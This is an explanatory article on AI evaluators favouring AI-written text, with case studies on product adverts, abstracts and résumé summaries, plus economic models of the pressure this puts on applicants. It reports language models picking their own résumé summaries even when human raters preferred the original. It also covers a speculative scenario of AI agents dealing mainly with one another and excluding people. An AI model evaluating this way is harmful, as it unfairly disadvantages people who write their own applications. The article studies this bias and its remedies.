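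The paper motivates its model with a test on 50 résumés from the right occupation and 50 from other occupations. For a product manager job, unqualified résumés rewritten by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least as well as the unedited qualified ones. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo brought no significant improvement on average. The scores came from simple open-source screening software, so AI-edited résumés can have an advantage even when the evaluator isn't a language model. A second rewrite by the same model changed little.

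As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer rewrite every résumé with its own language model and consider that version alongside the original. Applicants without AI then get a free rewrite, while those who already used AI gain little from another. They prove that this reduces the disparity between the groups, and that the disparity disappears as the number of rewrites grows. In the adoption game, the remedy would bring r closer to 1 and move the cost of rewriting from the applicants to the employer.

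### Waste, better writing and lost signals

Applicants can face the same pressure whether AI makes the selection better or worse. If the evaluator's preference is pure bias, the 100 accountants together spend $2,000 and the employer learns nothing new. Part of the $2,000 may be profit for AI suppliers, which is a loss to the applicants but not to society, but the applicants' time and the computing power are wasted. While only some applicants use AI, the bias can also place weaker applicants who use it above stronger ones who don't. That error disappears if everyone uses AI and it helps them all equally, but they still spend the money and time.

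If AI makes the résumés better, the total benefit can exceed the total cost. Suppose each clearer résumé saves the employer $30 by reducing mistakes about who can do the job. The accountants still spend $2,000 between them and still have a 10% chance each, but the employer gains $3,000. The applicants face a prisoner's dilemma whether or not AI improves the résumés, so an observer can't tell from the number who use it whether the money was wasted.

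*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of early careers. Workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and firms use the submissions to judge ability. When the output has no value beyond what it shows about the worker, as with exam answers, no worker gains from access to AI and many lose, as long as firms can still tell workers of different ability apart. If the output is valuable in itself and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains. A résumé is closer to an exam answer, since its main use is to inform the employer. A product description could have more value of its own if it helps a buyer choose.

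AI can also destroy information the employer used to have. The economist Michael Spence showed that productive workers can reveal their ability by getting an education, as Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains. Education can then act as a signal, which employers can use to judge quality because good candidates can produce it more easily. A well-tailored cover letter can work the same way.

Suppose an applicant gains $60 if the employer recognises them as strong. Each relevant detail in a cover letter takes a strong applicant $3 worth of time and a weak one $6. Ten details would cost a weak applicant $60, the whole gain. Strong applicants can therefore show that they are strong by including ten, at a cost of $30.

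Now suppose AI reduces the cost per detail to $1.50 for strong applicants and $2 for weak ones. A weak applicant could include ten details for $20, so strong applicants need 30 to make imitation unprofitable. Those 30 details cost them $45, which is $15 more than they spent before, even though each detail is cheaper and the employer learns the same thing as before.

Economists call this a rat race, after Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). People put in more effort than the work itself justifies because they don't want employers to mistake them for less able candidates. Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) shows formally that AI can have this effect, and that the extra signalling can cost more than AI saves even when employers still identify everyone's ability correctly.

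In Vaccari's model, a supplier can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to buy more assistance to stand out. Competition between suppliers doesn't necessarily relieve the pressure, because it lowers prices, which makes imitation cheaper and can raise the standard further.

AI can make strong applicants harder or easier to identify, depending on how much it helps different applicants. If it made each detail equally easy for everyone to add, no number of details would distinguish the strong applicants, and the employer would have to treat all letters as average. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* models a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan, whose quality depends on effort, expertise, chance and a boost from AI. Experts' and non-experts' pitches become harder to tell apart if the boost is similar for both groups or somewhat larger for non-experts.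 If the boost is much larger for experts, AI makes screening more accurate.

The same paper tested this with job candidates and entrepreneurs who wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Writers' access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9% less accurate overall. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and accuracy improved. The evaluators also became 6 to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as background investigations.

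In these signalling models, the reader has no bias towards AI text and is only trying to judge ability. Applicants still face pressure to use AI because their rivals can use it to look better. Removing AI–AI bias from the evaluator would therefore remove only part of the pressure.

An employer can instead rely on evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. In Vaccari's model, a long enough trial identifies strong applicants on its own, so nobody needs to buy extra AI assistance. But a shorter trial can be worse than none. In one example, 95% of applicants are strong, and the employer can tell them from weak applicants without a trial. If it adds a trial nine tenths as long as necessary, strong applicants need AI less, so the AI supplier earns more by helping weak applicants imitate them, and the employer can no longer tell the two groups apart.

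### When some readers are human

Human readers may mark an application down if they think AI wrote it. An applicant who doesn't know who will read it has to weigh this risk against the advantage with AI readers. Let m be the share of applications that AI evaluators read. Using AI raises the applicant's chance by g with an AI reader and lowers it by h with a human reader. If AI costs c and the prize is worth V, using it pays when

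m × g − (1 − m) × h > c/V

which is the same as

m > (h + c/V) / (g + h)

Suppose g is 3 percentage points and h is 2. If using AI costs $20 and the prize is $2,000, c/V is one percentage point. The threshold is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60%. If AI reads half of the applications, the average benefit is half a point, which is less than the one-point cost. If it reads 70%, the benefit is 1.5 points, which is more than the cost. The threshold would be 40% if using AI were free, and 33% if it cost $20 but human readers didn't penalize its use.

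The threshold also depends on how many rivals use AI. In the adoption game, the advantage AI use gives with AI readers falls from 4 points for the first user to 2.9 for the last. If the penalty from human readers stays at 2 points, the threshold rises from 50% to about 62%. An employer whose software reads 55% of applications would therefore lead some applicants to use AI, but not all.

The formula assumes that each application has one reader. If software screens every application and a recruiter reads only those that pass, the two effects multiply. Suppose AI makes an application 40% more likely to pass the software but 20% less likely to appeal to the recruiter. Its overall chance is still 12% higher (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). The recruiter's penalty would have to reach about 29% to cancel the advantage, because the recruiter never sees the human-written applications that the software rejected.

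### When adoption becomes locked in

Widespread adoption can occur without lock-in, where a style or supplier stays dominant because everyone else already uses it. In the worked example, applicants use AI because the evaluator favours it, and the advantage shrinks as more rivals use it. If the employer switched to an evaluator with no preference, r would fall to 1 and the accountants could immediately save their $20.

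For lock-in, the advantage has to grow as more people use AI, which could happen if wider use made the evaluator's preference stronger. Suppose r is 1.05 when nobody uses AI and rises steadily to 1.4 when everyone does. The first user gains only half a percentage point, worth $10, and has no reason to pay $20. But a lone holdout when everyone else uses AI loses 2.9 points, worth $57. Universal use and no use are then both stable, and the tipping point is at about 15% adoption. Below that, users give up AI, and above it, more and more applicants adopt it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) illustrates such thresholds with a party where some guests will dance as soon as one person starts, while others wait for a small group.

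An evaluator's preference for AI-made material can grow when it trains on such material. *Generative Ghost* (2025), which tested video search models, reports that replacing 20% of the real videos in the training data with AI-generated versions substantially increased the models' preference for AI videos, compared with training on real videos alone. The preference kept growing as the share rose to 80%. This is fairly direct evidence for the feedback that lock-in requires, but it comes from video search, and an employer's résumé screener may never train on the applications it receives.

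A search model can also learn to prefer AI text from the examples developers use to teach it what counts as relevant. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this preference to learned shortcuts, in which models rely on features that also happen to distinguish AI writing from human writing. Since the preference isn't inherent in such models, developers can reduce it by changing the training, which makes permanent lock-in less likely.

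The writer models could become more uniform too. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models a loop in which each generation of AI learns from content made with the previous one, and the range of outputs may narrow each time. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that something similar could happen in hiring. If an advantage for AI-written résumés persisted over many rounds, the style of the dominant models could become entrenched among applicants.

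Lock-in could also occur if human readers leave the process. If AI makes applications quicker to write, employers may receive more of them and leave more of the reading to software. This raises m, which gives more applicants a reason to use AI. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and Horton that supports the first step. In that experiment, giving generative AI to both employers and job seekers increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient. But employers can also give the text less weight. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that tailored applications on the freelance platform Freelancer.com became less useful to employers after AI writing tools arrived. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that employers turned to work histories instead.

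Expectations can also push people to use AI when there is no AI evaluator. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model researchers who either study their field in depth or use AI to produce papers with little understanding. Recruiters see the number of papers and the result of an interview, which some applicants pass by luck. If papers alone make someone worth hiring, the only stable outcome is that everyone who can use AI to produce papers does so, and recruiters ignore the interview.

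If recruiters also need applicants with understanding, several outcomes can be stable. In the worst one, nobody studies in depth, so recruiters assume that anyone who passes the interview was lucky, and they hire no one. A researcher who did study would put in the extra effort and still look like a lucky AI user. A more accurate interview makes better outcomes possible. If it catches 60% of applicants who lack understanding, and recruiters hire those who have many papers and pass, in-depth study is worthwhile for the most able researchers as long as the extra effort is less than 60% of the value of the job. But accuracy alone doesn't end the worst outcome while recruiters continue to assume that nobody has studied.

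## Product adverts, abstracts and film summaries: the first test of AI–AI bias

The adoption game assumes an evaluator that favours AI writing. Laurito and colleagues compared such a preference with people's choices and coined the term "AI–AI bias". Laurito, Davis and colleagues first presented the work in 2024 in a workshop poster, *AIs Favoring AIs*. The poster and a longer draft from the same year covered product adverts and abstracts of scientific papers. The final article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in the summer of 2025, added film summaries and newer open models. Its five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

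### How the experiments worked

The design follows a 2007 job-discrimination study in which Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical applications under either a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding name. In the AI experiments, however, no name or label identified the writer, so the evaluator could judge only the text.

The human texts described 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, GPT-4 turned the seller's description into a list of features, and the writer model then wrote an advert from the list without seeing the original. For each paper, the writer model wrote an abstract after reading the full text without the original abstract. For each film, it received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The human and AI film summaries could therefore differ in content as well as style, which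 makes the film comparison the least controlled of the three.

The 2024 draft used two prompts to generate the product text. One told the writer model to make the advert attractive to buyers, which tended to produce exaggerated claims. The other asked only for a product listing. The choice of prompt made almost no difference when GPT-4 was the evaluator. It chose GPT-4's text over the human text 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second.

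The choice prompts asked the evaluator to recommend a product to a client, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, not to judge which text was better. The products in each pair were functionally identical, and the prompt told the evaluator to pick one even if that was the case. An evaluator that keeps picking the AI version is therefore treating the prose as evidence about the product. Each pair appeared in both orders, and answers without a clear choice did not count.

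For the human baseline, Laurito and colleagues hired 13 research assistants through an online job board, with six working on each type of item. The assistants saw the pairs in random order, without knowing who had written what, and could say they had no preference. The AI-written texts they judged came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### What the evaluators and the assistants chose

In the draft, the human research assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time. Seven of the eight AI evaluators chose them 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. The eighth, a small Qwen model, chose them about half the time. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the AI evaluators were biased, because the human assistants saw no sign in GPT-4's prose that the products were better.

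They called the result for abstracts inconclusive. The assistants also preferred GPT-4's version, choosing it 60% of the time, so the evaluators might have been responding to better abstracts. The draft adds that style is more legitimate evidence about a paper than about an advertised product, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing.

The final article changed some of the human figures and put the two sets of choices side by side:

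| Item and writer model | Assistants choosing the AI version | AI evaluators choosing it | Difference | Assistants in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points | 28% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points | 29% |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points | 60% |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points | 46% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points | not tested |
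| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point | not tested |

The article makes a stronger claim about abstracts than the draft did. It treats the remaining 17 points as consistent with bias, even though the human assistants also preferred GPT-4's version. This follows from defining bias as how much more often the models chose AI text than humans did, but the result then depends heavily on an accurate human baseline.

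Żatuchin later recalculated the results for all 75 combinations of writer model, evaluator and type of item from the public data, and every one matched the published figure. For products, every evaluator chose the AI version more often than the assistants did, by 26 to 59 percentage points, so that finding doesn't depend on one unusual model.

### How reliable the comparison is

The draft's 28% comes from 214 judgments. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about six points, far too small to explain the gap. But a handful of people made all the judgments, so one or two with unusual tastes could have moved the average considerably. The article calls the human test preliminary.

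People favoured AI adverts more in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), which asked them to choose between adverts by AI and by human experts. The AI adverts won 51% of the time in a study with 400 participants. They won 59% of the time in a second study, which had 800 participants and used adverts built around persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. These were different adverts, but the results suggest that 36% may be a low baseline. Even a baseline of 59% would leave a gap of 30 points for GPT-4's product descriptions.

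People can still guess whether AI wrote an advert when its authorship is hidden. Meguellati and colleagues found a penalty of 21 points when participants correctly identified an advert as AI-made. If the research assistants also disliked adverts that sounded like a chatbot, that dislike would account for part of the gap, and the measure would overstate the evaluators' bias.

The draft also counted people's "no preference" answers in the total when calculating the human share, but left out the models' unclear answers. Leaving out both raises the human share for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%. GPT-4 itself chose those abstracts 77% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 12. For products, the human share rises only from 28% to 30%.

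Position bias made the preference for AI text look weaker. In the article, Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Żatuchin found that Llama 3.1 chose its own adverts over the human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among products for which it made the same choice in both orders. Position bias could also be hiding a preference in the film results for GPT-3.5, where evaluators and assistants appear to agree.

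The film results are also less stable. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 evaluated GPT-4's film summaries. GPT-3.5 chose the AI version 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of unclear answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. The article used the last run, but the first run's result was slightly below the human baseline of 58%.

Given these problems, the tests support a large bias for products and a modest, uncertain one for abstracts, but they establish little about films. Even the product result doesn't directly predict sales, because the two adverts described the same product and the evaluator had no differences in price, reviews or features to consider. In a real shop, such differences could outweigh the prose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) varied such features in a simulated shop and still found that AI edits to a description could substantially increase a product's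 market share.

### Style or identity

Yu questioned whether this was discrimination against humans. Since the evaluators were not told who had written each text, they may have been responding to patterns in style. Yu also proposed adding texts by human experts, in case the originals were amateur work.

Kulveit and colleagues replied that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that the preference might be a halo effect, in which a pleasing style improves the evaluator's opinion of the product. They argued that this would still be a mistake, with the same consequences for people who write their own text.

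Evidence from labelled texts favours the explanation based on style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Labelling a passage as human-written increased the preference for it by 34 points among AI models and 14 points among people. An evaluator can therefore favour unlabelled AI prose but mark it down when told that an AI wrote it.

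The preference might also reflect a familiar social bias. Human prose sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, nationality or ethnic background, which AI prose usually lacks. Laurito and colleagues suggest that evaluators may be penalising these signs. If so, the disadvantage would fall mainly on particular groups of writers. The study's data can't distinguish this from a general preference for AI style.

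### Tests with newer models

Later studies have tested parts of the finding, though mostly on summaries and stories. The results conflict.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models to choose between human and AI summaries of about 100 words. The models rarely chose the human summary. They favoured the AI version more strongly when the two had fewer words and phrases in common. When the summaries were similar, the models often chose based on the order in which they were presented. They even favoured summaries by a model with only one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Such a model seems unlikely to have consistently written better summaries than people, but the study had no human raters to check this.

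Larger models did the opposite in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked one human summary and five AI summaries of each source. They placed the human summary above a given model's summary 70 to 95% of the time, compared with 66 to 90% for human raters. Measured against the human baseline, these evaluators had no bias towards AI text and perhaps a slight bias against it.

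The experimenters excluded each model's scores for its own summary, but this can't explain the result, because a general preference for AI writing would still have affected the other scores. The instructions may matter more, since they told the evaluators to score how informative, faithful, coherent and concise each summary was. Both the evaluators and the human raters scored the human summaries higher for information and faithfulness, while some AI summaries matched or beat them on coherence. Laurito and colleagues gave their evaluators no such criteria, so style may have had more influence on their choices. They also used more capable models, and we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

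Newer models still have preferences that people don't share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how often models and people prefer answers with markdown, the headings, bullet points and bold type common in chatbot answers. Gemini models chose the formatted answer 33 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, and a Claude model 27 points more often. GPT-4o was within three points of the human rate. The human baseline was two people judging 30 pairs, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

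Tutone and colleagues' study of short stories is often a better match for the original finding, because people rated the human and AI stories about equally while the AI evaluator did not. The AI stories came from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluator was Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, which scored each quality in a separate prompt so that one score would not influence the next. The human baseline was 441 ratings by 115 people, or about two ratings per story.

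People and the evaluator disagreed more on some questions than on others. For novelty, people rated the AI stories 0.15 points out of five higher than the human stories, while the evaluator rated them 0.70 higher. For fluency, the gaps were 0.19 and 0.57. But for overall creativity they were almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.10, and for richness of detail people favoured the AI stories more than the evaluator did. This is partly because the evaluator gave almost everything high marks. It rated the human stories 4.90 for creativity, so the AI stories could score at most 0.10 higher.

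Translation complicates the human baseline. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so many readers may have seen them in an AI model's wording, which could have made the human and AI stories seem more alike to them. The study supports the claim that an evaluator can overrate AI writing, but it tested only one evaluator and gives no good estimate of how much it overrates.

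None of these studies repeats the product experiment with current models and a larger human panel. The summary results show that a capable evaluator doesn't necessarily prefer AI text, but not whether the same evaluator would be swayed by a polished advert when simply asked to recommend something.

### AI access as a gate tax

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could affect the economy. In the more conservative scenario, AI systems remain assistants that companies and institutions use to sort large numbers of applications, offers and proposals. The assistants favour those written with the best models, so people must pay for access to these models, a price the paper calls a "gate tax", or accept worse odds.

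The tax would harm people who can't pay, and Laurito and colleagues expect it to widen existing divides in money and education. They think it would also harm those who do pay, since the payment only protects them from the evaluator's mistake. Their product results give some support to the idea that sellers benefit from using a better model, since evaluators chose GPT-4's adverts 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's 66%.

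The size of the tax depends on whether cheap models can write in the favoured style. If a free model does as well as an expensive one, the remaining burden is mostly the time and skill needed to use it. Yu asks whether the remedy should be correcting the bias or giving more people access to AI. Wider access would reduce the inequality, but not the waste in the adoption game.

A more basic objection comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued that competition gradually reduces discrimination. An employer who rejects good workers out of prejudice loses them to rivals, and a company whose assistant rejects good offers should similarly fall behind. Laurito and colleagues respond that discrimination can persist in later economic models, which allow for search costs and imperfect reasoning. Their experiment suggests another reason it could persist. When two sellers offer the same product,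 the buyer loses nothing by choosing the one with the AI-written advert. Only the rejected seller is worse off, so competition gives the buyer little reason to replace the assistant.

### AI agents that deal with one another

The second scenario, which Laurito and colleagues call speculative, involves AI agents that buy and sell on their own. The most capable models might be available only to these agents or to the companies that own them. People could then no longer escape the disadvantage by paying for access to those models. If the agents favoured offers written by AI, they would increasingly trade with one another.

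Small disadvantages could accumulate. People who lose contracts have less money to invest, and AI agents that mostly deal with other agents build networks that leave people out. Eventually people might perform worse because they have had fewer opportunities. An agent could then cite accurate statistics as a reason to avoid them, even though earlier bias helped produce those statistics.

This argument depends on several assumptions that the experiments did not test. The evaluators made single choices between descriptions and never chose a trading partner. In repeated dealings, an agent could learn who delivers good work, so the prose should matter less. The scenario also assumes that some people lack access to a comparable model, since anyone with access could write in the same style. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that agents might also come to deal mainly with one another for reasons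 such as speed or cost, without any bias.

A track record may not be enough to remove the bias. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better one in half of the trials. The models then had to bet $100 on one of them. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. Yet when asked directly about trust, without seeing any results, the same models rated human experts as more trustworthy. This suggests that asking an agent whether it trusts people is a poor way to find out whether it will choose them, although the main results come from models available in mid-2024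 and the test involved predictions rather than trade.

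## Résumés judged by the model that rewrote them

In the product tests, the two adverts described the same item and differed only in their prose. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to hiring. They took résumés written by real job seekers, had nine language models each rewrite one section, and asked every model to choose between the human version and its own.

### How the experiment worked

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, and their owners wrote them before language models were in wide use. Xu and colleagues kept 2,245 that had an executive summary, the short paragraph at the top where candidates describe themselves. Each writer model received a résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The education, work history and skills stayed the same.

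The evaluator then received the two summaries in random order and had to pick the candidate with the stronger résumé, answering only "A" or "B". It received no job description or other part of the résumé. This isolates the effect of the summary but also gives it far more weight than it would have in a full application. In the cover-letter study by Pagan and colleagues, the advantages shrank once the evaluators also received the CV.

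Showing only the summaries creates a second problem, because the two versions didn't always contain the same facts. In one human summary, the applicant seeks a customer service job and mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving problems. GPT-4o's replacement lists a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. These facts came from the rest of the résumé, which the evaluator wasn't shown. A recruiter given the same two summaries might well have made the same choice.

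The lengths differed too. The human summaries ran from 3 words to 1,216, and about half were shorter than 32 words or longer than 84.

### What the bias figures mean

Xu and colleagues measure bias in two ways. Statistical parity is the simpler one and ignores quality:

bias = share of pairs in which the evaluator picks its own version − share in which it picks the human version

The evaluator has to pick one summary from each pair, so the two shares add up to 100%. With a bias of b, it picks its own (1 + b)/2 of the time. GPT-4o's bias was 97.6 points, so it chose its own summary in 98.8% of pairs.

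The second measure, equal opportunity, is the bias that remains when the two versions are equally good. Xu and colleagues estimated it with a conditional logistic regression, which compares the two summaries in each pair. The regression estimates how much a summary's odds of winning change if the evaluator wrote it, holding constant other measured features such as length, long words, emotional tone, the use of pronouns and verbs, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé.

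In the regression for GPT-4o, the coefficient on the model's own authorship was 2.305. The odds of it choosing its own version are therefore e^2.305, or about 10 to 1, so it would choose that version about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. The difference of 82 points is the reported bias.

| Evaluator | Bias before controls | Bias after controls | How often it picks its own version, after controls | Bias after controls when AI only polished the text |
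|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 91% | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 79 | 89% | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96 | 78 | 89% | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 86% | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 68 | 84% | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 67 | 83% | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 28 | 64% | 26 |

The study's headline range of 67 to 82% comes from the first six rows. It is easily mistaken for the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text, which was 83 to 91%. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) makes this mistake more likely by calling the figures "self-preference rates". So does a 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues, which gave an earlier range of 68 to 92%.

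The regression can correct only for what it measures. A count of long words doesn't capture that fluency in two languages is more useful to a recruiter than a friendly attitude. Comparing the summary with the rest of the résumé should capture some of this, since a summary full of facts from the résumé will resemble it more closely, but that resemblance only indirectly measures how much an evaluator learns.

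### The human annotators

Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and had three of them judge each of six comparisons. Three comparisons were between a model and the human writers, and three were between two models. Each person saw 30 pairs in random order without knowing who had written what.

With these judgments, the equal-opportunity bias is the difference between two rates of agreement, as it was when Wataoka and colleagues measured it for GPT-4. An evaluator that always chooses its own text scores 100 points, and one that always agrees with people scores zero.

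GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even where the annotators thought the human summary was better. This is better evidence of bias than the regression, because people can notice qualities that a word count doesn't measure. But Xu and colleagues don't report how often people chose the AI versions, so we can't calculate AI–AI bias.

The annotators also had a different task from the evaluators. They could open the full résumé and were asked which summary represented it more effectively, while the evaluators saw only the two summaries and had to name the stronger candidate. The annotators could find a candidate's qualifications in the résumé, but for an evaluator, a list in the summary could be the only evidence of them. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference rather than from a preference for AI prose.

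### When AI only polishes the text

In a further test, Xu and colleagues gave each model the human-written summary and told it to improve the wording without adding or removing any experience, skill or claim. The test removes much of this difficulty and is also closer to what many applicants do.

After controls, the bias was smaller, but the six larger models still chose the version they had polished about 73 to 84% of the time. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to 49 and Qwen's from 78 to 47, which suggests that extra facts caused much of their original bias. GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 67 to 63.

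The polished versions may also have been better. Many of the human originals contain clumsy sentences, and Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance for job seekers led to more hires. The polishing test used the regression controls, not new human judgments, so it can't show how much of the remaining preference people would share.

### Self-preference or a taste for AI text

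The study's comparisons between models suggest a broader effect than the self-preference it reports. When the models wrote summaries from scratch, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, and GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's over its own 70% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no preference between its own summaries and those of either other model.

After the controls, the largest gap between any two models was GPT-4o's 18-point preference for DeepSeek's text. The human annotations gave no statistically significant evidence of self-preference between models either. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13 points, but the margin of error ran from −22 to 47.

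In the polishing test, GPT-4o chose its own version over DeepSeek's or Llama's only about a quarter of the time. But it strongly preferred its own version to the human original. A general preference for AI-written summaries explains this pattern better than a preference for its own writing, and it fits Żatuchin's result for product descriptions. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no evaluator compared a human summary with one by a different model.

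### From pairs to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated a competition for interviews to estimate how the preference could affect applicants. They ran it 30 times for each of 24 occupations. Each run included two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by the candidate and one by the evaluator. The evaluator then picked four finalists from the ten summaries. Without any bias, it would pick two AI-written summaries and two human-written ones on average.

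The reported advantage of 23 to 60% is a gap in percentage points, because the study's charts, including those for each evaluator in the appendix, plot the AI percentage minus the human percentage, with zero for an even split. The r of 1.4 in the adoption game treats the advantage as a ratio, but the actual ratio is larger.

If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 23 points means that AI versions took 61.5% of the places and human versions 38.5%, a ratio of 1.6. A gap of 60 points means 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4. If the percentages are the chances of selection within each group of five, the ratios are 1.8 and 7. All four ratios are above the r of 1.4 in the worked example. With an r of 4, the last accountant without AI would have a 2.5% chance of being shortlisted instead of 7.1%.

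A real employer's r is probably much lower. The evaluator again saw only summaries, so it could also have favoured those with more facts here. Each comparison was also between two versions of the same candidate, whereas real applicants differ in ways that can outweigh the wording. The ranking of occupations may be more informative than the size of the gap. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automobile work and agriculture.

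### How far presentation alone moves a screener

Wording matters less if the evaluator is good at spotting qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well evaluators do this, using 186 real job descriptions. For each job, a language model generated a résumé that met the requirements, and then versions with one, two or three relevant qualifications added or removed. Nine evaluators compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

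When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one about 90% of the time, GPT-5 about 87% and GPT-4o mini about 55%. When they differed by three, these figures rose to 99%, 98–99% and about 92%, respectively. In most of the failures, the models refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. In a check on real résumés from Reddit, accuracy was 9 points lower on average.

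Castleman and colleagues also gave the evaluators pairs with identical qualifications but different wording and different signs of race or gender. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 98% and 99% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B declined in only 18%. The evaluators in the study by Xu and colleagues could not decline. A strong model may judge two candidates equally good and choose by style only because it has to answer. An employer with ten interview slots forces the same choice on the model whenever applicants near the cut-off are equally qualified.

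Smaller models are much less steady. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and made five versions of each candidate's résumé. One was an ordinary résumé with bullet points. The others added redundant phrases, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI tool would, or imitated the damage software does when it extracts text from a document. An automatic check rejected any version that changed the facts.

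Six open models, each with two to eight billion parameters, scored every résumé separately. Chen and Xiao then compared two candidates' scores in the original format and again after changing the format of both résumés. The outcome changed in 28.5 to 45.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate, giving the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions changed with the format.

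These rates overstate how often presentation outweighs competence. A fifth of the pairs were equally competent candidates, whose order means little, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change. In a breakdown for Qwen 2.5 7B, imitating extraction damage changed 47% of decisions, compared with 40% for AI polish.

Both candidates received the same treatment, so the experiment shows that scores are unstable, not that polish raises them. Instability alone gives applicants no reason to use AI, since a rewrite is as likely to hurt as to help. Applicants face pressure to adopt AI only when evaluators consistently prefer AI-written résumés, as Xu and colleagues found the larger models did.

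The form of verdict an employer asks for also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for verdicts in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. Direct comparisons were sensitive to the order of the résumés, so scoring each résumé separately is safer, though it doesn't remove a preference for AI writing.

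### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on the original summaries. The first added an instruction not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the text, and to focus only on the quality of the content. The second had two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, vote alongside the evaluator, with the majority deciding. The small models had shown little preference for their own summaries. The figures are points of bias after the regression controls:

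| Evaluator | No remedy | With the instruction | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well only for Llama. GPT-4o still chose its own version about 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the instruction disrupts self-recognition. But it also tells the evaluator to concentrate on content, which could make style less important whether or not the model recognises its own writing.

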